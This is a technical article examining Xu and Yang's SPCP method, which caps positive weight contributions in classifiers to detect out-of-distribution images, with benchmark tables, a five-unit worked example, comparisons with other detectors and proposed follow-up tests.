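Without the cap, the unfamiliar image looks much more familiar than the familiar one. With the cap, the order is correct.

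Capping can also create an error. Suppose another unfamiliar image has features of 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. None of its contributions exceeds 3, so its energy score stays at 5.04. That is below the familiar image's score before capping, 7.29, but above its score after capping, 4.33. The cap lowers the familiar image's score by about 3 points because that image relies on unit 1. Training with the cap could reduce this drop by teaching the network to spread familiar images' contributions over more units.

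### How much SPCP improves detection

Xu and Yang tested SPCP on OpenOOD with ResNet-18 networks. The table gives the FPR95 on near-OOD images, followed by far-OOD images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, energy | 61.34% / 41.69% | 55.62% / 56.59% | 60.24% / 34.86% |
| Ordinary training, softmax | 48.17% / 31.72% | 54.80% / 58.70% | 54.82% / 35.43% |
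| Ordinary training, ReAct | 63.56% / 44.90% | 56.39% / 54.20% | 62.49% / 28.50% |
| SPCP, energy | 31.67% / 20.54% | 55.21% / 50.59% | 59.77% / 30.43% |

SPCP roughly halved both errors on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, it lowered the far-OOD error by 4 to 6 points but changed the near-OOD error by less than half a point, which is too little to distinguish from variation between runs. Accuracy changed by less than half a point on each dataset.

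SPCP has a smaller advantage over the softmax probability than over the energy score. On CIFAR-10, the advantage falls from about 30 points to 17 for near-OOD images and from 21 to 11 for far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, an ordinary network with the softmax probability has a near-OOD error 5 points lower than SPCP's. Xu and Yang's comparison with the energy score is a fair test of the cap, but someone choosing a detector should compare SPCP with the best simple score.

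The effect again varied between datasets, which the averages don't show. For the CIFAR-100 network, SPCP lowered the error on textures from 62.35% to 54.87% but slightly raised it on CIFAR-10 images, from 59.21% to 60.10%. A CIFAR-10 truck resembles the classes of CIFAR-100 far more than a texture does, so misfiring units may cause less of the error on near-OOD images. These images may instead activate the same combination of units as a familiar class, which a limit on individual contributions can't prevent.

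Xu and Yang also capped contributions only during training or only at test time. They report this comparison for CIFAR-100.

| When the cap applies | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.62% | 56.59% | 77.25% |
| Training only | 55.49% | 51.96% | 77.70% |
| Test only | 60.28% | 53.66% | 76.94% |
| Both | 55.21% | 50.59% | 77.70% |

Training with the cap and removing it at test time gave most of the far-OOD improvement, so the benefit must come largely from what the network learned. Adding the cap only at test time helped on far-OOD images but raised the near-OOD error by almost 5 points. We would expect this if familiar images lose part of their score and some near-OOD images do not, as in the five-unit example.

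The test-only row can also be compared with ReAct, because both methods adjust an already trained network. Capping contributions gave 60.28% on near-OOD and 53.66% on far-OOD images, while ReAct, which caps features, gave 56.39% and 54.20% (lower is better). Xu and Yang argue that working with individual weights is more effective than working with features. For this network, capping contributions was better by about half a point on far-OOD images, well within the variation between runs, and ReAct was clearly better on near-OOD images.

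Having a cap matters more than moving it during training. On CIFAR-10, Xu and Yang also trained with the cap fixed from the start at SPCP's final value. This gave 35.19% on near-OOD and 26.69% on far-OOD images, worse than SPCP but much better than ordinary training.

On CIFAR-100, SPCP increased AUROC for a WideResNet-28-10 and a DenseNet-101 as well as the ResNet-18. The DenseNet's far-OOD AUROC rose from 76.16% to 78.68%. On a dataset of sounds, SPCP reduced the FPR95 from 76.95% to 69.20%. These results make it less likely that the improvement is specific to one architecture, but they don't show why it occurs.

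### Does the cap work by reducing concentration?

The best results came from capping far more than a few dominant weights, as we can calculate from Xu and Yang's settings. They chose ρ separately for each dataset, using validation images that included unfamiliar ones.

| Dataset | Share capped | Contributions capped per image | Change in near-OOD FPR95 | Change in far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
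| CIFAR-10 | 30% | about 1,536 of 5,120 | −29.67 points | −21.15 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | about 256 of 51,200 | −0.41 points | −6.00 points |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.2% | about 205 of 102,400 | −0.47 points | −4.43 points |

On CIFAR-10, the cap affects an average of about 154 contributions per class. If only a few weights dominated the predictions, capping those few should have been enough. Xu and Yang suggest that a network with fewer classes can tolerate a stricter cap because its classes compete less for the same units, which may explain the choice of settings. But with so many contributions capped, the large improvement on CIFAR-10 is evidence for limiting positive contributions in general. The gains are much smaller on the two datasets where the cap affects only the largest contributions.

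A cap also limits the size of the logits, which is separate from how concentrated the contributions are. Doubling all the features of the familiar image in the five-unit example doubles every contribution but leaves the effective number unchanged. The energy score then rises from 7.29 to 14.41 without a cap, but only from 4.33 to 4.45 with a cap of 3. SPCP can therefore keep an unfamiliar image with large features from scoring high, even if its contributions are no more concentrated than usual.

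LogitNorm rescales the logits to a fixed length when it computes the training loss, so the network can't lower the loss just by making all its logits larger. T2FNorm does something similar with the features. Unlike dropping or capping, rescaling multiplies all contributions by the same factor, so it doesn't directly change how concentrated they are.

Xu and Yang report these results for near-OOD and far-OOD images, with the baselines taken from OpenOOD.

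| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPCP | 31.67% / 20.54% | 55.21% / 50.59% | 59.77% / 30.43% |
| LogitNorm | 29.34% / 13.81% | 62.89% / 53.61% | 56.46% / 26.11% |
| T2FNorm | 26.47% / 12.75% | 58.47% / 51.25% | 55.01% / 25.37% |

LogitNorm and T2FNorm both do better than SPCP on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but worse on CIFAR-100. A network therefore doesn't need an explicit limit on individual contributions to improve as much as it does with SPCP. But training with either method might spread the contributions as a side effect. Measuring the effective number in these networks would show whether it does.

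SPCP seems to help beyond what controlling the logits' length achieves. When Xu and Yang combined it with LogitNorm on ImageNet-200, the far-OOD error fell from 26.11% to 21.95% and the near-OOD error from 56.46% to 55.33%. This is some of the better evidence for SPCP. The improvement could come from less concentrated contributions, or from the cap affecting large positive contributions more than small or negative ones.

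The energy score depends on the general level of the logits, but the softmax probability doesn't. In Xu and Yang's ImageNet tests, ITP lowered the FPR95 from 58.41% to 22.51% with the energy score, but only from 66.95% to 62.44% with the softmax probability. Most of ITP's benefit therefore seems to come from correcting the level of the logits. By contrast, SPCP raised the far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about 2.4 points with either score, from 79.77% to 82.17% for energy and from 77.76% to 80.22% for softmax, so it probably does reduce some misplaced confidence.

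Xu and Yang also combined SPCP with KNN, which scores an image by comparing its features with those of training images and doesn't use the logits. The far-OOD AUROC rose only from 82.40% to 82.52%. This suggests that, at least for this measure, SPCP improves how the last layer uses the features more than the features themselves.

### Can concentration be changed by itself?

None of these experiments changes only how concentrated the contributions are. DICE and ITP change the logits by removing weights, and SPCP retrains the whole network, which can change its features, weights and logits. Xu and Yang's plots indicate that contributions become more spread out, but neither the detection tests nor their comparison with stronger L2 regularisation separates this effect from the others.

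Changing concentration alone can't affect detection, because rotating the axes of the final features changes the concentration but leaves every logit, and so every energy score, the same. Concentration can matter only if unfamiliar images disturb individual units in the network's own coordinates, raising some far above their usual level but not the rest.

One could test Xu and Yang's claim without training another network. One could compare the effective number for the top logit between unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts and those it rejects. If Xu and Yang are right, the accepted images should have more concentrated contributions. Replacing the few highest contributions in these images with their averages on familiar images of the predicted class should also make the detector reject many of them, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen contributions should have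 much less effect.

A test of the training method could compare SPCP with a cap on the total size of the logits, set so that both networks produce similar logits on familiar images and are equally accurate. The case for concentration would be much stronger if SPCP still detected more unfamiliar images and its advantage increased with the effective number. Repeating the training-only and test-only comparison on CIFAR-10, where SPCP's improvement is largest, would also help.

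### What the logits leave out

Some differences between familiar and unfamiliar images don't affect the logits. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 512 features into ten logits, so the feature vector can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür and colleagues (2025) find that directions that barely affect the output are useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

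The five-unit example has such directions too. An image with features of 4, 4, 6, 8 and 0 gives logits of 7.2 and 4.8, the same as the familiar image with features of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. Any score based on the logits alone is therefore the same for both images, although three of their features differ.

A cap can reveal this difference. With λ = 3, the new image's energy score falls to 3.37, while the familiar image's falls only to 4.33. The new image loses more because three of its contributions to A exceed the cap and its large negative contribution remains. Before capping, its contributions to A were less concentrated than the familiar image's, with an effective number of 3.8 compared with 2.06, so capping helps here to detect an image whose score did not depend on a few dominant weights.
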